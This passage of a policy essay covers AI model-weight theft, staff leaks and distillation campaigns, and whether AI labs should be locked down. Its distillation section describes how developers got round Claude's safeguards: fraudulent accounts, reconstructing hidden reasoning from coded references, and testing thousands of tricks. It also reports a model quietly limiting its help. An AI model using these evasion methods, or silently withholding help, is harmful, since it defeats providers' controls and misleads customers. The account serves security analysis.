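Even for the known cases, we can rarely tell what would have happened without secrecy. DARPA's stealth contest between Lockheed and Northrop comes closest to an experiment, but the two companies were evenly matched, while the Soviet Union and China were not America's equals in stealth. The British and Soviet copies of the Nagasaki bomb are hard to compare because the two projects differed in funding and priority. Gross's study of wartime patents has a proper comparison group, but it measures the harm secrecy did at home rather than how long it delayed an enemy.

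A better sample would start from secret programmes rather than known leaks, so that it included secrets that were kept. A researcher with clearance could list every special access programme that began in, say, 1985, and record for each when a rival first had the information and when it first had the capability. The sample would still miss undetected leaks.

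## How knowledge and models leave AI companies

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run it. A thief who takes the file therefore gets the whole product at once, whereas Soviet engineers had to copy Rolls-Royce's Nene jet engine part by part. AI companies also have secrets of older kinds, such as methods, recipes and their engineers' skill.

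### What a rival could take

A language model learns in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In post-training, its developer improves it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Training the strongest models takes thousands of chips working together for weeks.

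| What the company has | What it gives a rival | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model | Chips to run it, and the knowledge to train a better one |
| Training methods | Fewer failed experiments | Chips, data and engineers |
| Data | Material for improving a model | A model good enough to learn from it |
| Engineering skill | Large training runs that don't break down | Chips, and ideas about what to train |

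Of everything that can leave an AI company, model weights are the most useful on their own. Stealing them removes the learning time and nearly all of the building time from the formula for catch-up time. But the weights don't show how to train the next model, so they become less useful as the company develops better ones.

Methods are probably the hardest to guard, because a good one may fit on a page or be explained in a conversation. A company needs both chips and engineers to gain much from them.

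A small amount of the right data can greatly improve a model. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took a model that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had made freely available, and trained it on 1,000 problems and the reasoning a Google model wrote for them. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, it beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at competition mathematics. Alibaba's model was already strong, though, and the same examples would probably have improved a weak one much less.

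### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of engineering information. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains its models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service. According to the original indictment, he pasted the material into the notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

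Prosecutors first accused a former Google engineer of stealing more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and presented over 2,000 pages at trial, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The material covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Prosecutors did not mention any model's weights in the charges.

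While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company called Zhisuan. One of its documents said that the company had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Ding also had an intern use his badge so he would seem to be in the office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, ruling that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in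 prison. The usual range was zero to six months, but the judge thought this too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

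There is no public evidence that anyone trained a large model with Google's files. Zhisuan claimed in a pitch to investors that it only needed to replicate Google's platform, but the Soviet experience with a complete Japanese memory plant suggests this was optimistic. The case is stronger evidence about security than about how useful the files were, since an ordinary employee copied them for a year from one of the world's most capable technology companies.

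### Have weights been stolen?

No leading company has publicly confirmed the theft of its strongest model's weights, but two smaller leaks have happened. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an unfinished version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

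In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' conversations, but had not reached the systems that held the models. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. Companies therefore don't always announce thefts, and some may not notice them, as the US Navy failed to notice John Walker's spying for 18 years.

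### Staff and publication

Employees can take methods to a competitor without copying any files. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies can still sue over documents, as xAI did that August when it accused a former engineer of taking secrets as he left for OpenAI.

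Researchers also move from the United States to China, though less often. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. However, a 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had never left China to study or work. That makes it less likely that DeepSeek depended mainly on people trained in American laboratories.

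The companies used to publish much more. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld the size, training data and training method of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

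### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and showed that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It withheld the training algorithm, the data and the size of the model. It also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

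DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to use, along with a paper on how it had trained the model.

The paper's central method, group relative policy optimisation, starts by having the model write several answers to the same problem. A program checks them, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares each with the rest of the group:

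score = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely. The model doesn't need examples of reasoning, as long as a program can check its answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any such examples, and its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

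DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which spared its readers some experiments. It withheld its training data and training code.

DeepSeek published the scoring formula in February 2024, seven months before o1, which is the best evidence that it found the method independently. OpenAI's announcement probably still helped by proving that large-scale reinforcement learning would produce good results. Unlike IBM and the NSA, which could keep quiet about differential cryptanalysis, OpenAI could hardly hide a product it was selling.

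OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek used its models' outputs. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, went further and said DeepSeek had created R1 through an attack of this kind. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some containing text written by other AI systems.

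Both sides could be largely right. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not easily have copied it, but answers from other OpenAI models may have improved the model DeepSeek built R1 from. DeepSeek's training method works without OpenAI's help. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a simple number game for less than $30.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when a competitor covertly distills their models, usually in breach of the terms of service.

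A stronger model's reasoning is especially valuable to a rival because training on it can let the rival skip some rounds of reinforcement learning. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a model trained on good examples can solve more of the problems it is given in reinforcement learning. It then learns from harder problems, and each round builds on the last.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published that September, named seven developers.

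| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

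The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks come to about 860,000 a day, a much faster rate than Moonshot's. Lawfare describes an earlier letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic gave a lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. Both figures can be right if the campaign more than tripled its pace after 5 June, or if Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba. The September report says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

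The counts don't measure how much training data the companies obtained. Some of Moonshot's traffic consisted of requests from its own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded these requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In most of its requests, Zhipu asked Claude to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. However, Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected.

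Anthropic tried to hide Claude's detailed reasoning, as OpenAI had with o1. Instead of the reasoning, it sent a customer's program a coded reference that Claude could look up later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and asked Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another developer ran more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick, and then used the successful tricks on a larger scale.

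A developer can also avoid contact with Claude altogether. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had collected them from Claude's users, and that MiniMax ran a service reselling American models through a shell company. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thought such purchases would be harder to stop than direct attacks.

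The forwarding also gave an American company access to Chinese and Russian secrets. By Anthropic's account, a user probably linked to the Chinese army uploaded surveillance footage of one person to what the user believed was Kimi. DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed live passwords for a Russian government database.

### The other accusations and the replies

OpenAI made similar claims. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 30 September it said it had disrupted a campaign, dating back to July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked the core group to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Google reported a single campaign of more than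 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

In October the news site The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. None of the three companies had confirmed this when IBTimes UK wrote about it.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when it covered the accusation in June (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said the claims came from anxiety about losing American dominance and that the whole industry uses distillation. He is right that distillation is common, but this does not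 answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters in October.

Outsiders cannot check most of these accusations, because the American companies have not published their server logs. The companies also have a commercial interest in the matter, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Still, three competing companies described similar conduct, and in an advisory on 8 September the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The agency may have relied partly on the American companies' evidence.

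It is much less clear how much distillation helped. Anthropic said in February that the Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. *s1* shows that 1,000 reasoning examples can help a good model a lot, so the campaigns were large enough to matter. But nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how their models would have performed without the data.

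### Closing the route

On 12 October Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less reasoning because of new safeguards, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had tied reasoning more closely to one account and conversation, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said that fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests set off the filters.

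Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the estimate is based on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that the company does not know how long the safeguards will hold. Because of the safeguards, some developers had to rewrite their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged customers for some of the requests it blocks.

The distillers may have switched to other models. Sources told reporters that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, and switch to an older Claude model and a competitor's product because their safeguards were weaker. When several companies sell similar models, a distiller can succeed if just one of them has weak safeguards.

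### Guarding the weights

Distillers use a service that the company sells to the public, so protecting the weights is a separate task. The usual starting point for that task is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

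| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals and small groups looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

An AI company can slow the theft of a model by limiting outgoing traffic, because model files are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit a second, but would need more than nine days at ten megabits a second, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does not protect a training method that an employee can remember.

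In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had adopted more than 100 security controls for its newest model, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic aimed to stop sophisticated criminals and most other attackers outside governments. It did not claim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted it, or the most sophisticated insiders. This protection seems closest to RAND's SL3, though it falls short of that level on insiders. Outsiders have few ways to check such claims.

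### Restricted release

A company can also keep its strongest model away from the public. Anthropic has not released its two Mythos models for general use, and it limits how much they will help attackers break into computers. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against them, while the campaigns against its public models had grown. This is the clearest sign so far that restricted release blocks distillation, although distillers may have avoided Mythos only because they could not get accounts.

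Restricting a model also limits a kind of leak that was not possible with earlier technologies, such as the IBM computers copied for Ryad. A strong model can do some of the work of building new models, so a customer gets engineering help as well as answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research model designs, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs.

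Anthropic responded by making Fable less useful for building rival models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that recent models can speed up their own development. The limits cover work such as setting up large training systems and designing AI chips. As the title suggests, customers might not be able to tell when the model was giving them less help.

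### The gap between closed and open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. The time these open-weight models take to match the best closed models roughly measures how long a closed model's lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to eight months.

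The lag depends on which tests people use, and developers can tune a model to do well on well-known ones. The estimates compare only models that the public can see, so they understate the lead of a closed company with a stronger model in reserve. The lag is also different from the gap between the United States and China, since some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies don't. Both 2025 estimates came before the distillation campaigns that Anthropic counted in the spring and summer of 2026, so they cannot show how much those campaigns narrowed the gap.

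## Which lessons carry over to AI

Advanced AI has only some of the features that helped earlier leads last.

| Feature that helped a lead last | Earlier case | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Having an example is not enough | Stealth aircraft | Not for model weights, if the thief has chips |
| Rivals lack skill or industry | Soviet copies of IBM computers | Partly, since China has the researchers but limited access to the best chips |
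| Few outsiders are looking for the answer | Differential cryptanalysis | No |
| Few insiders know the crucial part | IBM's cipher team | Rarely so far |
| Use reveals little | Crypto AG | Not for models on sale |
| The leader keeps improving | IBM after System/360 | Yes, at great expense |

### Weights, methods and chips

A thief with suitable chips can use stolen model weights immediately, without the reverse-engineering that the Nene jet engine required. The closest earlier case is probably the cipher keys that John Walker sold to Moscow, which were also usable immediately. But the US Navy could change its keys after his arrest, whereas an AI company cannot disable stolen weights.

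Training methods are more like cryptanalysis. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report based partly on a workshop with 20 experts, found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect. The core idea of the transformer, for example, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might for years.

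In 1974 hardly anyone outside the NSA and IBM could have found differential cryptanalysis, but several companies in the United States and China now run similar experiments on similar models. DeepSeek had published the scoring formula behind R1 before OpenAI announced o1. A typical training method will therefore probably stay exclusive for months, whereas differential cryptanalysis stayed exclusive for 16 years. An unusual method that nobody else thinks to look for could stay exclusive much longer.

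Customers can detect some of the methods used to build a model more easily than others. RAND's researchers point out that a subtle training technique may leave no visible sign, while anyone can notice that a model reasons before it answers. Customers can also put a thousand questions to a model for a modest fee, whereas nobody outside the US Air Force could order a thousand test flights of an F-117.

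A company can avoid this exposure by using its best models only in-house. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave clear answers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and interviewees also mentioned pressures to release models, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting.

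Large-scale training is closer to building stealth aircraft or making chips, because a rival needs equipment and practised engineers as well as instructions. A thief who lacks these could still sell a stolen training recipe to someone who has them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced chips to enriched uranium and cites a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

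The Soviet Union, however, was short of good chips, software and experienced programmers. China has strong researchers and companies that already train competitive models, so it is much better able to use technology it gets from abroad. Smugglers have also brought it large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips despite American export controls. The chip shortage probably still slows Chinese developers, but that delay comes from the controls, not from secrecy.

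### How fast a lead runs out

A stolen model ages quickly because its developer keeps training better ones. RAND researchers estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold. Together these increase effective computing power about fifteenfold a year, so a leading model stolen a year ago was trained with about a fifteenth as much as a new one.

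One important exception is a model good enough to do AI research, which might keep its value much longer because it could help the thief build its successors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers this the most worrying kind of theft because a country that had been far behind could use the model to catch up.

Rivals may also need less computation to catch up than before. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, covers models released between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach each level of test performance. Across the levels, that amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. In one example from the full version of the post, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family beat a predecessor released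 seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training computation.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a poorer rival must wait:

waiting time in years = log(leader's computation ÷ rival's computation) ÷ log(yearly fall in the computation needed)

Suppose the rival can afford a tenth of the computation that the leader used.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis | Rival's wait |
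|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | An older estimate, for 2012–2023 | 25 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median | 10 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's overall judgement | 9 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months |

The older estimate covers only pre-training, so part of the difference comes from counting post-training too. MIRI's method is also sensitive to individual models. xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point for one level, and about a week later Anthropic released a model that reached the same level with far less computation. That gap doesn't mean training became that much more efficient in a week. Newer models may also do better partly because their developers tuned them to the tests, or because they use more computation when answering.

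The post's overall judgement of 20-fold therefore has a range of 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic who called the method unreliable still thought 3-fold was too low, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one level of performance. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* similarly estimates several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of only three- to fourfold, though not all of them measure how fast rivals catch up.

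Part of this speed may come from the leaders' openness. MIRI's post notes that later developers can train on an earlier model's answers, and that one company's success shows the others what is possible. A developer that kept a model in-house and unannounced would deny its rivals both advantages. Nobody knows how much this would slow them, because the estimates rest on models that outsiders could test.

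### What secrecy costs the developer

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for training methods, meant to stop the same kinds of attacker as RAND's five levels for model weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and telling only the relevant teams about sensitive research. At the third, companies ban personal devices from AI research and monitor staff for unusual behaviour, and the work begins to suffer noticeably. The fifth includes isolated buildings, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments, which is a problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

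The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that strong protection required such measures and that they were costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth the cost.

Strict security could hurt safety research more than other work. In *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (January 2025), Dan Braun of the safety organisation Apollo Research argues that much of the most promising safety work probes the newest model to see how it misbehaves. Many people need wide access to the model for this, which strict security would prevent. Researchers would also wait for approvals, see fewer results from other teams and perhaps be unable to take large amounts of data out of an experiment, in case it revealed the weights. Braun thinks companies should still accept these drawbacks. His argument is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it.

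Outsiders find it harder to check safety when companies are secretive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes gaps in the evidence to how little companies disclose, especially about models they use only internally, though it accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires this. The Navy's A-12 is a warning, because a cost analyst who spotted the trouble within a day or two of seeing the figures had waited months to see them.

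Much of the information outside reviewers need would be of little use to a rival developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, says companies can publish general details of a model's risks without weakening security, and already produce much of this information for internal use. Results from tests for dangerous abilities could help a rival or a terrorist if they included the prompts that drew out those abilities, but a company can leave the prompts out.

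Companies would also lose researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing them would send some of them abroad, possibly to the competitors the rules were meant to hold back.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much security rules slow an AI company. The best evidence on how secrecy slows invention is still Gross's study of wartime patents, in which secrecy orders reduced later inventions, especially by small firms. Secrecy may slow AI companies less than it slowed those firms, because their staff can still build on secret work unless the company restricts it to separate teams.

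### The case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for strict secrecy in June 2024, in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that better algorithms could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, so it made little sense to restrict chip exports and leave the algorithms unprotected. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and some talked about them at parties. He thought only dozens of people at each company needed the details of any given breakthrough, and that the company could vet and monitor them. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. But firms whose secrets leak may not announce it, so this example may make secrecy look easier than it is.

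Aschenbrenner also used a case from the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks the switch to heavy water doomed the project. Some historians doubt this, because another German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much. Even so, the case is a good example of secrecy working by hiding which approach succeeds.

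Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by saying that a 10% slowdown would be bad for a company that accepted it alone but good for the country if every company did. He argued that the United States would be better off keeping 90% of its progress to itself than having all of it stolen.

The argument depends heavily on the 10%, which is an assumption. Suppose the next generation of models takes two years at full speed:

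- at 90% of full speed it takes 2 ÷ 0.9 = 2.2 years, a delay of nearly 3 months
- at 70% it takes 2 ÷ 0.7 = 2.9 years, a delay of about 10 months

Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by three to eight months. If rivals were that close because of their own research, a 30% slowdown from tighter security would erase the leader's entire lead. If they were close because they copied the leader, the slowdown would hold them back too, and the benefits of security could make up for the delay. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

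Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest. There is no public proof that China stole such a breakthrough in that time. Linwei Ding's theft from Google came earlier and mostly concerned chips and data centres. But the prediction may have come true through a theft that went undetected. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, says foreign powers have probably already penetrated the companies.

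He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Chinese developers stayed within months of them, and DeepSeek's published methods and the large distillation campaigns explain a good deal of that without any stolen algorithm. He seems to have underestimated distillation, since his essay is about spies, hackers and talkative employees rather than paying customers.

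Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drew a different lesson from DeepSeek in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He already expected weak security to let China steal American models and methods, so China's own progress hardly changed his view of the gap. If he is right, better security would have a large effect on the gap, but that effect would shrink as Chinese research improves.

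Another argument for starting early is that security takes a long time to build. In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage argues that one generation of models can help make the next one safer, but secure chips, data centres and staff clearances take longer to put in place than the gap between generations. The lock-down would also have to cover suppliers. Gladstone AI notes that factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, and that moving production to the United States would take years. Stealth aircraft were easier to protect in this respect because the Pentagon chose the contractors and was the only buyer.

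### Protection against terrorists rather than superpowers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think trying to secure models against a superpower's best spies would take years, drive out foreign researchers and still fail. They would instead protect models well enough to stop terrorists and employees who want to publish the weights on principle. They recommend stricter limits on access to the weights, better background checks, and an international ban on releasing models with an expert virologist's skills.

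Their main concern is that once weights are public, anyone can use them and nobody can recall them. They think a theft by China would be less dangerous than public release, because China also wants to keep such models from terrorists. But several leading Chinese developers publish their own weights, so a stolen model, or one built with its help, could end up online.

The three also argue that a successful lock-down could provoke an attack, because a country that feared its rival was about to build a vastly superior AI would sabotage the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. A secret American project in the desert would be visible to satellites and would alarm China. They therefore want governments to let each other see enough of their data centres to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary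 one.

Green and Long's work on concealed weapons shows a difficulty with the theory that governments can deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A government can only threaten to sabotage a project it knows about, and it cannot easily reveal how it would do so without helping the other side prevent it. No country is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI training, so the theory remains untested.

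### Open models and the nuclear analogy

Supporters of open models argue that secrecy preserves a lead for only a few months, while openness lets thousands of outsiders test, repair and adapt a model without its maker's permission. Some also think AI helps defenders more than attackers. Open models have already helped research. For example, the group that trained *s1* started with one of Alibaba's.

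Advocates of openness often cite computer security, where experts distrust "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), companies in that field also warned that disclosure would hurt innovation, but greater openness does not appear to have crippled the industry. DES supports the case for openness up to a point, because it survived decades of public attack on everything except its short key. But a cipher's users can still keep their keys secret, while a developer that publishes a model's weights has nothing left to hide and cannot fix the copies other people already have. Computer security is therefore a better argument for publishing flaws and test results than for publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

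Others object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, though the comparison is popular among scholars. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that none of its ingredients is as easy to control as uranium or plutonium, and that it does not divide countries into those that have it and those that don't. A country gets much of the benefit of being a nuclear power from one crude bomb, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it improves.

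An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI has no sharp line between civilian and military programmes. The United States could classify nearly all nuclear information as soon as it was created because few businesses needed it, but a similar law for AI would cover products that millions of people use.

Kahn and Horowitz see export controls as a way to gain time, and think governments should decide how to use it. They concede that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, could give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both expect something of that kind, which explains much of their disagreement with Kahn and Horowitz.

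### Would a leader spend its lead on caution?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly for safety. He argues that a lead of one or two years would let it spend an extra six months making sure a superintelligent system was under control, whereas with a lead of one or two months it would have to race. His argument depends on the leading country using the time this way.

The Manhattan Project carried on at full speed after American investigators in Strasbourg found papers in late 1944 showing that Germany was far behind. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but only one, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. The war with Japan was still going on, so the project's leaders had other reasons to hurry.

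The same project did check one catastrophic risk. Some physicists had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable chance at three in a million and that calculations put the risk below this. Compton gave the figure in an interview many years later, so it may be less exact than it sounds. The check took little of the project's time.

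Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but it also tested two bombs that summer and kept building more. The Soviet test of 1949 made it hurry. Oppenheimer and other advisers recommended against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb that autumn, but President Truman overruled them in January 1950. This history supports Aschenbrenner's fear that a narrow lead would cause haste more than his hopes for a wide one.

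Some precedents are better. The NSA used its secret knowledge to help strengthen the DES encryption standard against an attack not yet publicly known, though it also pressed for a shorter key. In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a nuclear test ban would favour the United States, which was ahead in warhead design. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused testing from that autumn until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The American lead made restraint easier to accept, but the Soviet Union also held back.

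AI companies have sometimes used a lead to delay a release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023, when it was ahead of its competitors. Some of that work would also have made GPT-4 a better product. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models off general sale because of their hacking abilities. Both leads were over the public market, and no evidence shows that protection from foreign spies created them.

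Security against China would also not slow American competitors. A company two years ahead of China and two months ahead of another American company can safely use only two months of its lead, unless the government or an agreement holds its American competitors back. Braun thinks that several Chinese and Western groups would probably be less than a year behind the first company to match human abilities, and that only strong intervention by the US government could stop them from following.
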